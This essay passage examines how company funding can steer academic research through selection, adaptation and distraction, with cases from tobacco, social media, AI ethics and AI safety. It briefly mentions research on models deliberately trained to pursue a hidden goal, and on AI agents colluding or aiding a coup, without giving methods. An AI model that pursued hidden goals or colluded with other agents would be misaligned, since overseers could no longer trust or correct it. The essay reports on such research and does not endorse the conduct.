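Holman and Bruner name three conditions for the effect. Scientists must start with different methods, because otherwise the company cannot pick those whose methods favour it. The field must give influence to productive scientists. And the company must be able to choose whom it funds. A company that runs its own fellowship easily meets the last condition. Amazon did not meet it in its fairness programme, because it left the choice of winners to the National Science Foundation.

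Even without company money, the scientists often settled on the worse treatment when their methods differed a lot, because some methods made B look better than A. The company's money made this problem worse.

Scientists leave the field at random in the simulation, whereas in real universities those who publish little are more likely to lose their jobs. Adding this to the model would probably strengthen the effect, because recipients of company money would then be more likely to stay in the field as well as being more productive.

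#### Public money can make it worse

Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public funder that supported any scientist who ran more than a certain number of tests. Some scientists passed this threshold only because a company had already paid for extra tests, so they received public money as well, and the field became less accurate. When the public funder ignored company-funded tests in judging productivity, its money made the field more accurate.

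There is some evidence that public money follows company money in real life. *What, Me Worry?* (2021), a review of research on universities and companies, cites a finding that moderate involvement with companies improves a researcher's reputation and her chances of winning public grants. Unlike in the simulation, this advantage has a limit. Researchers who work with companies a great deal suffer for it, because colleagues stop seeing them as academics.

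The same review explains why many studies of university–company partnerships are so favourable. These studies usually count publications and rank the journals, and the heart drug research would have looked like a success by those measures.

### What if the company doesn't know whom to fund?

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company knows exactly how each scientist's methods are biased, which no real company does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) presents a simulation in which the company has to learn this.

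In the simulation, 100 scientists investigate one hypothesis, which is true but which a company would like people to reject. Each scientist has her own fixed chance of getting the right answer, and the average chance is 55%. The company does not know these chances at the start. After each round it becomes more willing to fund the scientists who gave it the answer it wanted and less willing to fund those who didn't. It learns nothing about scientists it has not funded, so it makes half its funding decisions at random to try new people.

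This company learns crudely, because at the learning rate Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report, a scientist's latest result almost completely replaces the company's earlier opinion of her. It still prevented agreement on the truth in many of the 400-round runs. When the scientists' methods differed enough, it could lead most of them to accept the false answer. A real company could have much the same effect without a sophisticated plan, by renewing the grants whose results it liked.

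The researchers also tried a funder that chose scientists at random. When it was the only funder, the scientists did much better. When it worked alongside the company, the scientists took longer to agree on the truth and sometimes never did, but the company needed a more varied group of scientists to mislead the field.

This is encouraging for random funding, with some reservations. The random funder could pay for as many scientists as the company could, and a public agency may not have that much money. Random funding also preserves whatever mix of methods already exists, which helps in this simulation because the average scientist is right slightly more often than wrong. And Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not test a merit-based funder, so the contrast between random and merit-based funding comes from two different models. (Whether real funders should use lotteries is a separate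 question.)

Neither simulation shows how much selection happens in any actual field. They show that it could happen among honest people, and under what conditions.

### A worked example

The effect of extra output is easy to calculate in a small invented field. Ten laboratories each run 10 studies testing whether AI chatbots harm their users. Because their methods differ, five laboratories find harm in 60% of their studies and the other five in 40%, so half of the 100 studies find harm.

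A chatbot company then triples the output of the second five. Later a public funder pays for another 100 studies. The table gives the totals under three ways of distributing the public money.

| Stage | Studies by laboratories that find harm 60% of the time | Studies by laboratories that find harm 40% of the time | Share of all studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
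| After the company's money | 50 | 150 | 45% |
| Public money goes to the most productive laboratories | 50 | 250 | 43% |
| Public money is split evenly | 100 | 200 | 47% |
| Public money goes only to the first five | 150 | 150 | 50% |

The company has turned an even split into a majority for "no harm", although no laboratory has changed its methods or hidden a result and the number of studies that find harm has also risen. That majority could matter to a regulator who counts studies. The company also has more favourable results to advertise, because the number of studies that find no harm has risen from 50 to 110. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how a company can combine the two strategies, first paying for more of the research it likes and then circulating the favourable results.

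An even split of public money dilutes the company's effect without removing it. In the last row the effect disappears, but only because the public funder knows which laboratories the company supported. The funder can't correct for company money that researchers haven't disclosed. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto make the same objection to Holman and Bruner's remedy of ignoring company-funded work.

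The example also doesn't show who is right. If chatbots cause harm in 40% of the situations the laboratories study, the company has moved the published record closer to the truth. Holman and Bruner's result is worrying because they assume the company's product is the worse treatment, and anyone who applies their model to a real dispute has to argue for that assumption.

Social media research may be a real example of the number of papers shifting a field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing, where company ties were common, as on platform dynamics. Papers on misinformation sharing received fewer citations on average, but because there were more of them, the two subjects had similar citation totals. The researchers suspect that company funding helps explain the difference in the number of papers, but cannot show that it does.

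### Proposals written to suit the funder

Researchers can also change their plans to win money. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that scientists who needed grants from the tobacco industry had good reason to change their research questions, since they could see which ones the industry would not fund. They expect academics who seek money from technology companies to do the same, even if no company asks them to.

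Unlike industrial selection, this changes what the researcher does without necessarily changing what she believes. She might think the most urgent question is whether a company should sell a product at all, and still propose a study of how to make the product's errors more equal across groups of people.

Adaptation can have a large effect because a laboratory that switches methods leaves one group and joins the other. If one of the first five laboratories in the example adopts the second group's methods to get the company's money, the share of studies finding harm falls from 45% to under 44%, nearly as far as it fell when the public funder gave 100 studies to the most productive laboratories.

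Funding can also affect people who never receive a grant. If a company funds ten proposals out of a hundred, the other ninety applicants may have spent weeks developing ideas they thought the company would like, and some will pursue those ideas with other money.

### True research that distracts

A company can influence public debate without affecting any finding about its product. It can fund good research on something else.

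The tobacco industry's research funding is the best-documented case. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in over 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with people who protected public health. They set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which funded independent scientists and had distinguished ones as advisers. By 1986 the Council claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

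Most of the money funded research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. The Council preferred basic cancer research and studies of other possible causes of lung disease, including pet birds. The grants were also useful in court. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, the jury saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

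Some of this science was valuable. Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls this kind of funding "industrial distraction" and cites Coca-Cola's support for research on inactivity and obesity as another example. A reader who sees many papers about exercise and few about sugar may conclude that exercise matters more, even if every paper is correct.

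The same paper argues that technology companies have used this approach by directing attention to users. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing doubtful posts. Nudges may work, and a company has an ordinary commercial reason to find out, but the research still treats the problem as something users cause.

Research that distracts from a problem is hard to tell apart from a reasonable choice of topic. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, for example, and somebody should study it. A critic has to show either that the money drew scientists away from more important work or that the number of papers misled the public about what mattered. Critics of the tobacco industry could do this partly because they had the industry's own records.

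### Where the tobacco comparison fails

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the comparison to AI and argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in confusing the evidence, because confusion delays action. On this view, a company could gain from funding AI safety research, even if all of it were excellent, as long as governments waited for the results before making rules.

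The evidence about intent is much weaker for AI companies than for tobacco companies. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, so historians can read why the industry funded what it did. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies are trying to influence academia. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to be positive about its technology, and a former Google employee's account of using a professor to influence policy. The court documents about Meta that O'Connor described are about social media. None of this shows that an AI company has chosen its ethics or safety grants to hide a danger.

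The companies' knowledge may differ too. Tobacco companies privately accepted the link with cancer while they publicly disputed it. At a workshop reported by the National Academies, a speaker named Michaels said that fossil fuel companies had likewise understood climate change very accurately while they paid groups to claim that scientists disagreed. Nobody yet knows whether future AI systems will escape human control, so a company that funds its favourite approach to the problem may simply believe in it. Some AI companies also advertise the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction, whereas the tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes killed anyone. (Critics who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms will find this less reassuring.)

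Cigarettes and AI are also very different products. Cigarettes have few benefits, and doctors can count the people they kill. AI has many good uses, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede that showing how a recommendation algorithm hurts a democracy is much harder than pointing to a death.

In one respect, though, AI companies may have more control over research than tobacco companies did. Scientists could buy cigarettes to study, but they have to ask an AI company how it trained its model or what an unreleased version can do.

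### Can the models describe AI ethics and safety?

In both simulations, scientists are trying to find a correct answer. Some questions in AI ethics and safety also have correct answers, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice more often than its predecessor. A laboratory that writes easy test questions will get more reassuring results than one that writes hard ones, and a company could fund the first laboratory without corrupting anyone.

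Other research depends on a choice between standards, so two honest researchers can disagree without either making a factual mistake. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold the program, replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true. A company in Northpointe's position could fund academics who already preferred its measure of fairness, and most papers might then call its product fair. The models describe how that majority could arise, but nobody can use them to show that it is wrong without first deciding which measure is better.

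The models fit least well when researchers disagree about which subject matters. Suppose that five of the ten laboratories study discrimination by AI systems, five study how to monitor AI agents, and each produces ten studies. If a company triples the output of the monitoring laboratories, their share of the field's studies rises from 50% to 75%. If public money then pays for another 100 studies at the most productive laboratories, that share reaches 83%.

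In the earlier example, the same amount of company money changed the share of studies finding harm by only five percentage points. Laboratories that use different methods still often reach the same findings, but a laboratory that studies monitoring produces no findings on discrimination. Selecting researchers by subject could therefore change a field far more than selecting them by method. The result would also be harder to call an error, because every study might be sound.

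Nobody has to lose a grant, either. The discrimination laboratories still run 50 studies. They are worse off only if something they need is scarce, such as students, jobs or the attention of governments. Students probably are scarce, because each one can join only one laboratory. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, company money gives a scientist a better chance of training the next newcomer. A company that pays for a studentship can have a more direct effect, by putting the newcomer in the laboratory it prefers.

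Whether a rise from 50% to 75% distorts the field depends on how much research each subject deserves. Someone who thinks that monitoring was badly neglected could see the company's money as a correction, while someone who studies discrimination could see it as a takeover. The heart drug dispute ended when researchers counted the deaths, but no trial could settle a disagreement about how much research each subject deserves.

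## Has company money shaped the questions that AI ethics and AI safety ask?

Critics in both fields say that it has. In AI ethics, they say company money favoured problems that engineers can fix, such as unequal error rates, over the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. In AI safety, they say it favoured work that makes the companies' products better. Each charge combines several claims. Some are documented by records or counts, some are consistent with evidence that also fits other explanations, and others are only asserted.

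### Fair face recognition, or none?

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), he argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions on what they sold.

On his account, a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban it. Companies tend to support the first two options and oppose the third. In 2019 San Francisco and three other American cities banned face recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. A company that wants the milder law benefits from research on making face recognition equally accurate for everyone, but not from research on whether the police should have it.

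In late 2018 Ochigame also watched an industry group, the Partnership on AI, draft a statement to Californian officials about software that scores defendants to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership. The draft treated the software's bias as a technical problem that better data could solve, but research by Ochigame's group had led the group to oppose such software outright. Joichi Ito, who ran the Media Lab, complained privately to a financier that the Partnership would "water down" what the lab tried to say.

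The final statement did add that many experts thought no one should be detained on a score alone. Ochigame thought the large companies in the Partnership gave up little by conceding this, because none of them sold the software. He may have been too harsh, since the report the Partnership published in April 2019 listed ten requirements for such tools and found that existing ones largely failed to meet them.

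Companies' preference for adjustments over bans is documented. But Ochigame only asserts his largest claim, that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the companies' agenda. He counts neither the projects nor the money. His main example is also problematic as evidence about company money, because two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, provided most of the $27 million fund behind much of the research he describes, with support from the Knight Foundation. The money was not Microsoft's, although Hoffman sat on its board.

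In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made the stronger claim that companies pay for academic ethics research to create the illusion of action and stall real regulation. His claim about their motive remains unproven without internal records like those that exposed the tobacco companies. The European Union banned several uses of AI in 2024, so if the companies were trying to stall regulation, they at most delayed it.

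### What a fairness metric leaves out

A fairness metric measures how differently a system treats different groups. One of the simplest is the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 guidelines on hiring. It compares the share of applicants selected from each race, sex or ethnic group. Under the guidelines, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination. So if hiring software passes 50 of every 100 men, it has to pass at least 40 of every 100 women to meet the rule.

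This test is useful because anyone with the numbers can run it, and an employer cannot easily explain away a bad result. But an employer who chose staff by lottery would usually pass, so the test doesn't show whether the software picks people who can do the job.

The rule can also miss unfair treatment of a smaller group. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the software passes 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 black men and 30 black women. It has passed 45% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants, and 45% of men and 40% of women. Both comparisons satisfy the rule, because 40 is 89% of 45. Yet black women pass at only 60% of the rate of white women.

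A researcher could fix that by checking combinations of race and sex, but she could not use a metric to decide whether rejected applicants should be able to appeal, or whether employers should use the software at all.

In 2021 researchers at Northeastern University published an audit of hiring software made by Pymetrics. The software gives applicants a series of tasks and scores how closely their responses resemble those of the employer's successful staff. The audit found that the software satisfied the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics had given the researchers access to its source code, paid for the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

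The audit appeared at FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) use it as their main example of how company money affects the field. They object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness and ignored the balance of power between employers and applicants. For example, software that has passed an audit can help an employer defend itself against people who sue for discrimination.

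The auditors said in their paper that Pymetrics chose the question but did not alter their methods or results. The question was reasonable, because regulators, not Pymetrics, wrote the four-fifths rule, and somebody ought to check whether companies that claim to meet it do. Young and colleagues suspect that the paper would not have appeared if the software had failed, but they are guessing.

Pymetrics's use of the audit is harder to defend. The company advertised its software as "independently audited", and employers could not have learned from this that Pymetrics had decided what the auditors looked at.

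### Would computer scientists have done this anyway?

One reply is that computer scientists like formal problems, whoever pays them. A numerical definition of fairness can lead to a theorem or a better algorithm that they can publish, but an essay on whether a system should exist may not help a young computer scientist get a job.

History gives this reply some support. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell showed in 2019 that American researchers on educational and employment tests had produced many numerical definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, long before today's AI companies existed. (Both of them worked at Google, so a suspicious reader may want to check the old papers.)

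The origins of the modern field fit both explanations. Cynthia Dwork worked at Microsoft and was lead author of the 2012 paper that arguably founded research on algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her. She also said that her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted to avoid regulatory problems with it. Microsoft apparently backed an interest she already had for commercial reasons, rather than changing her mind about what mattered, much as the drug companies in Holman and Bruner's history backed cardiologists whose methods suited them.

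Companies have also paid for research that goes well beyond technical fixes. According to The Intercept, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded the AI Now Institute at New York University. Ochigame lists the institute as an example of industry's reach into universities, but in 2019 the institute called for a ban on using emotion-recognition software in important decisions about people's lives.

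Technical fairness work is prominent. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of ethics papers, the most common topic was bias in automated decisions, followed by the lack of suitable fairness metrics, bias in what models learn and bias in data. But the collection also includes work on software that manages employees, people who cannot appeal against automated decisions, and the treatment of workers who label data. All the papers came from FAccT and AIES, two conferences run by computing societies, so one would expect technical work to be common even without company funding.

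Young and colleagues describe FAccT as close to the companies. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms, and nobody on its executive committee came mainly from a civil rights or activist organisation. They also cite an anonymous survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, in which one respondent said that some questions are hard to ask in industrial research. However, company sponsorship does not seem to have kept out work hostile to the companies, since FAccT published their paper. Its sponsors in 2019 were five companies and six foundations, although the list doesn't show who gave the most.

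Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in 2020 that AI researchers at companies specialised in deep learning and did less work than academics on AI's social and ethical implications. The study did not test whether companies look for similar interests in the academics they fund, though it would be natural for them to do so.

The evidence is therefore consistent with the claim that company money pushed AI ethics towards technical fixes, but also with the claim that computer scientists would have gone there anyway. Comparing computer scientists who have company grants with colleagues who have only public ones would help to separate the two. If both groups wrote about metrics equally often, company grants would look much less important. It would also help to look at lawyers and philosophers, whose professions do not favour metrics. If they began writing about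 metrics after they received company money, a computer scientist's preference for technical work would not explain the change.

### What academics told interviewers

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in six university AI networks for *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*. The interviews took place between May 2022 and March 2023. The United States, Britain and Australia each had two networks and 30 interviewees in the study.

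Some interviewees had changed their research agendas to match what interested companies. One humanities academic said that with a free choice, "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar." The same person described building a career the university would recognise and a research agenda somebody would fund. Another said that humanities researchers were "rebranding" themselves as AI ethics researchers because funders valued the topic and had cut support for the humanities.

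If that is common, some of the growth in AI ethics comes from people whose titles changed more than their research topics did. A funder who counts them as new researchers will overestimate what the money achieved.

Much of the pressure came from universities and public funders rather than from companies. National funders wanted research with "impact", which in practice meant applied work with partners outside the university. An academic's promotion or a network's funding could depend on these partnerships. Many academics also had insecure jobs and expected to move between universities and companies, so they had reason to stay on good terms with possible employers. A researcher might therefore adapt her work to industry without receiving a company grant.

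The academics who resisted did so quietly, by arguing against narrow definitions of AI that would have excluded their work and by describing their projects in ways that sounded closer to companies' interests. For example, a philosopher who wants to study consent might propose a project on "trust in AI products" and then study consent, having changed only the title. But if the funder expects results about trust, she may end up studying trust instead, and someone reading her proposal could not tell which she had studied.

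Not everyone wanted to resist industry influence. When the interviewers asked about its risks, several people worried that companies would lose interest in their research. They feared that universities and the media were exaggerating what AI could do and that companies would be disappointed.

Berman and colleagues also noticed that participants described their aims in terms of "scale" and "generalisability", much as technology companies do. They think participants had absorbed the companies' way of thinking. This is possible, but scientists wanted general results long before technology companies existed.

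Some academics said in the interviews that they had adapted their questions to suit funders and employers. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because Berman and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 said so. People who avoid companies altogether are also less likely to join a network meant to bring companies and universities together. Interviewees may not recognise influence on themselves, or may blame funders for changes they would have made anyway.

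### Safety research that improves the product

Critics of company funding for AI ethics complain that it makes the companies' products look acceptable. In AI safety, critics complain that the research makes the products better, and that companies prefer to fund research that does so.

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from the smallest version of InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, an earlier model more than a hundred times as large.

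Few safety methods have been worth as much money as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its defenders reply that it also reduced risk. InstructGPT's answers were more truthful than GPT-3's, and less toxic when users asked it to be respectful. They were not noticeably less biased, and an ethics researcher might have made bias the priority. Companies are also much more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their product than one that makes it slow or expensive. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method, has defended it as a necessary step towards techniques for supervising more capable systems.

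Calling research "safety" is harder to defend when it measures only how capable a model is. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better, so a company could report progress on safety by building a more powerful model. On others, such as tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, more capable models looked more dangerous. A funder who wants research that companies would not do anyway could start with benchmarks where scores do not rise automatically with general ability.

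Some safety research has been shown to help companies sell AI. This doesn't make the research bad, but it weakens the case for paying a university to do it. A company has good reason to pay for a method that its customers will like, so a donor who funds the same work may only save the company money.

### Topics that companies leave to others

The 1,780 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected cover some problems that matter to customers now and others that may never matter to them. The most common problems were poor design choices, models that work only on the data they learned from, and unreliable benchmarks. Buyers of AI systems would like these solved. But the papers also cover AI systems that improve themselves, groups of AI agents that collude, and the use of AI in a coup, and there is little market for work on these. The two researchers drew many of the papers from a list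 of 35 organisations, including companies, charities and a government institute, but did not compare the organisations' topics.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared the research topics of companies and universities. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their interest in bias declined. The researchers found little work on several problems that appear after release, such as addictive or persuasive features, mistakes in medical and financial advice, and copyright breaches.

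Companies have a reason to avoid some of these subjects, since a study showing that a chatbot is addictive could help someone sue its maker. A more mundane explanation is that testing a model before release is part of making it, so the people who make models also write papers about testing them.

Another map, by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, covered 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identified three subjects on which the companies had published little or nothing and seemed to have little incentive to do more:

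- models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehaviour
- the safety of many AI systems interacting with one another
- new kinds of AI designed to be safe from the start

The first prediction has held up poorly. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic published a study in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. The second subject may also be getting more attention, since Mace AI, the funder of the Virginia fellowship, is interested in it. Companies' incentives can change quickly when their products do, so it is risky to infer from those incentives what companies will never fund.

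Both maps cover what companies' own staff publish, which may differ from what companies pay academics to study. Grant terms are more direct evidence. Nvidia's British pledge and OpenAI's 2023 competition show that companies choose the subject of some safety grants. The evidence is consistent with these grants having drawn academics away from studying addiction or copyright, but no one appears to have followed the recipients to find out.

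### Influence without payment

A company can also affect what academics study without giving them anything. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control. Universities depend on those companies to study this kind of AI, which gives the companies influence over what the public knows about it. She compares this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War.

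Different kinds of access allow different questions.

| What an outside researcher has | What she can study | What she still cannot study |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model through its API | How the model responds to her questions | What happens inside the model |
| A model she can download | What happens inside it, and how further training changes it | Which training data caused a behaviour |
| A model with its training data and saved copies from each stage of training | When a behaviour appeared, and what might have caused it | How people use the model in practice |
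| Records of users' conversations | What people ask for, and how their use changes over months | Safeguards that the company has not released |

Few companies release both a model's training data and the copies saved during training. In 2023 the non-profit EleutherAI released both for Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 154 saved copies each. Researchers can use them to study, for example, how a model comes to memorise private information. But these models are far smaller than the best commercial ones and may not behave in the ways that worry people most.

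Academics who study a model through a company's API can also lose access to it at short notice. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' warning that it would withdraw Codex, a model that writes computer code. About a hundred academic papers had used it. After researchers complained, OpenAI offered to keep it available to them. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to stop anyone's research. Most of those researchers had probably never asked the company for a grant, but they still needed its permission to repeat their experiments.

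Social media research shows how incomplete data can steer a study. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask what those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories can study how much time teenagers spend on the platform but cannot check this finding.

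AI companies hold similar records of what people say to chatbots. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research on people who use ChatGPT for emotional support, for which OpenAI used automated tools to analyse nearly 40 million conversations. The results were not especially flattering to the company, since the heaviest users tended to be lonelier. But the research depended on OpenAI's willingness to do it, because no outsider could have analysed those conversations without the company's help.

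Researchers can sometimes get around the problem. WildChat offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and collected a million of them. But people who agree to let strangers read their conversations may not confide in a chatbot the way others do.

There is documented evidence that access limits which questions outsiders can answer. Whittaker's broader claim, that dependence gives companies significant influence over universities, is consistent with this but harder to test, because an academic who cannot get the data for a study usually does a different one. Since she wrote, models that anyone can download have made academics less dependent on APIs, but companies make many of those models too and decide what to release with them.

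Computing power also limits research. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap, but finding out whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the material and one without. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this in 2025 with models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Models of that size are small by commercial standards, but few doctoral students could afford to train them. Even a student whose stipend comes from an independent source may choose to test a finished chatbot instead, because she can complete that experiment before her funding runs out.

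## Can a funded academic criticise the company that pays?

Some academics have criticised a corporate funder and lost nothing. Other researchers say they lost their jobs for criticising a technology company, but in each case the employer gives another reason. The critics also had different financial ties to the companies. A company's own employee faces a greater risk than someone who holds its grant, and a professor whose university took a gift for something else may face none.

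### Criticism that companies tolerated

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru reported that Microsoft's face-analysis software got the sex of 20.8% of darker-skinned women wrong, and that IBM's did even worse. At the time, Gebru was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, and Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, to which IBM had promised $240 million over ten years for a joint AI laboratory.

Both companies improved their software. Microsoft did not dismiss Gebru, who left for Google later that year. IBM went on funding the laboratory, though Buolamwini worked in another part of MIT and did not depend on IBM's money. But engineers could address this criticism by collecting more varied photographs and retraining the system. It would be more informative to know how Microsoft would have treated a postdoctoral researcher who argued that it should stop selling face analysis.

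Funded academics have also called for tougher laws. In a 2017 paper, a Google-funded team at the Oxford Internet Institute argued that new European data protection law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Other legal scholars disagreed, and a student opinion column in Stanford Politics suggests that Google's money may have affected the team's conclusion. But the team treated the missing right as a defect, warned that the law might prove toothless, and proposed changes that would have put more duties on companies like Google.

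### Google and Timnit Gebru

Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. She had written a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google already used such models in its search engine. They criticised the models' energy use and the biased text used to train them, and questioned whether companies should keep making them larger.

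Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. The head of Google's AI research said the paper ignored relevant work and fell below the company's standard. According to VentureBeat, Google employees said the company had dismissed her in retaliation for her views and had censored her paper.

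The case is better evidence about employment than about grants. Google could order its own staff to take their names off the paper, but it could not order Bender or a co-author who was a doctoral student at the University of Washington to do so. The paper appeared at FAccT the following March. If Bender's laboratory had relied on Google grants, she could still have published, though she might have worried about getting the next grant.

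### Harvard, a think tank and a secret sponsor

Joan Donovan ran a research project on online disinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School and was preparing a public archive of leaked Facebook documents. In December 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity of Facebook's founder and his wife, promised Harvard $500 million for a new institute on natural and artificial intelligence. The Kennedy School later told Donovan to end her project, and she left in 2023. She claims that Harvard pushed her out to protect its relationship with Facebook and the donors.

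Harvard denies this. It says that its rules required a faculty member to lead the project, that Donovan was not one, and that it could not find anyone suitable to replace her. It also points out that it published the archive. The charity denies any part in her departure, and in 2024 *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that former colleagues disputed parts of her story. Her project did not depend on Facebook's money, so her claim is that a gift to one part of a university can endanger a critic in another. Proving or refuting that would require knowing what Harvard would have done without the gift.

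The clearest link between a company's money and a critic's departure comes from a think tank, where staff are much easier to remove than tenured professors. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given over $21 million to New America in Washington. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who led its team on monopolies, praised the European Union for fining Google. Schmidt made his displeasure known, according to *The New York Times*, and within about two months New America told Lynn's team to leave. Its president said that Lynn had failed to be open with colleagues and that the content of his work played no part in the decision.

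Academics can hardly decide whether to criticise a funder, or whether to work for it, if they don't know who it is. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research non-profit, admitted that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been forbidden to criticise OpenAI, but many of them had not known it was the funder, because Epoch AI's contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI until a few weeks earlier.

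### The quarrel over Munich

Facebook's gift to the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics institute caused a public dispute before the institute had published anything. Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new AI ethics institute?*, warned that experts who take technology companies' money risk being gagged. The German federal government disagreed, saying in an answer recorded by the parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) that outside money, including from companies, does not call the independence of research into question. That may be right about a university's legal position, but it does not address what a researcher on a temporary contract will choose to say.

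Facebook may also have been free to stop paying its five-year gift after the first $1.5 million without giving a reason. This account of the gift letter comes from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so not a strong source. If it is right, the institute had to hope for renewal every year instead of only at the end of the five years.

Lütge, the institute's director, warned Facebook that it could not hand over the money and then ignore the findings, Times Higher Education reported. This is very mild criticism. The institute, IEAI, still lists Meta (formerly Facebook) among its "past and current supporters", but doesn't specify which are current.

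One test of whether the institute's researchers felt free to criticise Facebook would be whether those working on social media were gentler about the company than similar researchers elsewhere. Counting the institute's papers about Facebook would be a weaker test. Its first projects ranged from self-driving cars to regulation, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019), and someone who studies the ethics of cars has no particular reason to write about a social network.

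### Why these cases are weak evidence

Journalists report dismissals and public quarrels. They rarely hear about a professor who criticised the company funding her and had her grant renewed, or about one who decided not to write a critical paper. So the known cases are not a fair sample, and they could make company funding seem either more or less of a constraint on criticism than it is.

A company that has never ended a grant over criticism may still deter it. Suppose two companies each fund 50 academics. One would tolerate any criticism, while the other would end the grant of anyone who called its main product too dangerous to sell. All 50 academics at the second company know this, so nobody writes that paper. Neither company ever ends a grant over criticism, and their records look the same. A third company that punished one critic would have a worse record than the second, although its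 academics evidently felt freer to speak.

If a company has never punished an academic it funds for criticising it, those academics might be completely free to criticise it, or they might all be deterred from doing so. The number of critical papers helps a little to tell these apart, but academics who publish no criticism might also think the company's product is safe.

Academics who hold back criticism of a company seldom leave any record of doing so. Stanford Politics reports that Mohamed Abdalla, one of the two brothers who counted computer scientists' ties to companies, had been told "not to push" his criticisms of technology companies, and we know about this advice because he ignored it.

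Some people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons will sincerely believe that their views were to blame. Employers often cannot discuss personnel decisions in public, and a university with a large donor has a reason to deny such a claim whether or not it is true.

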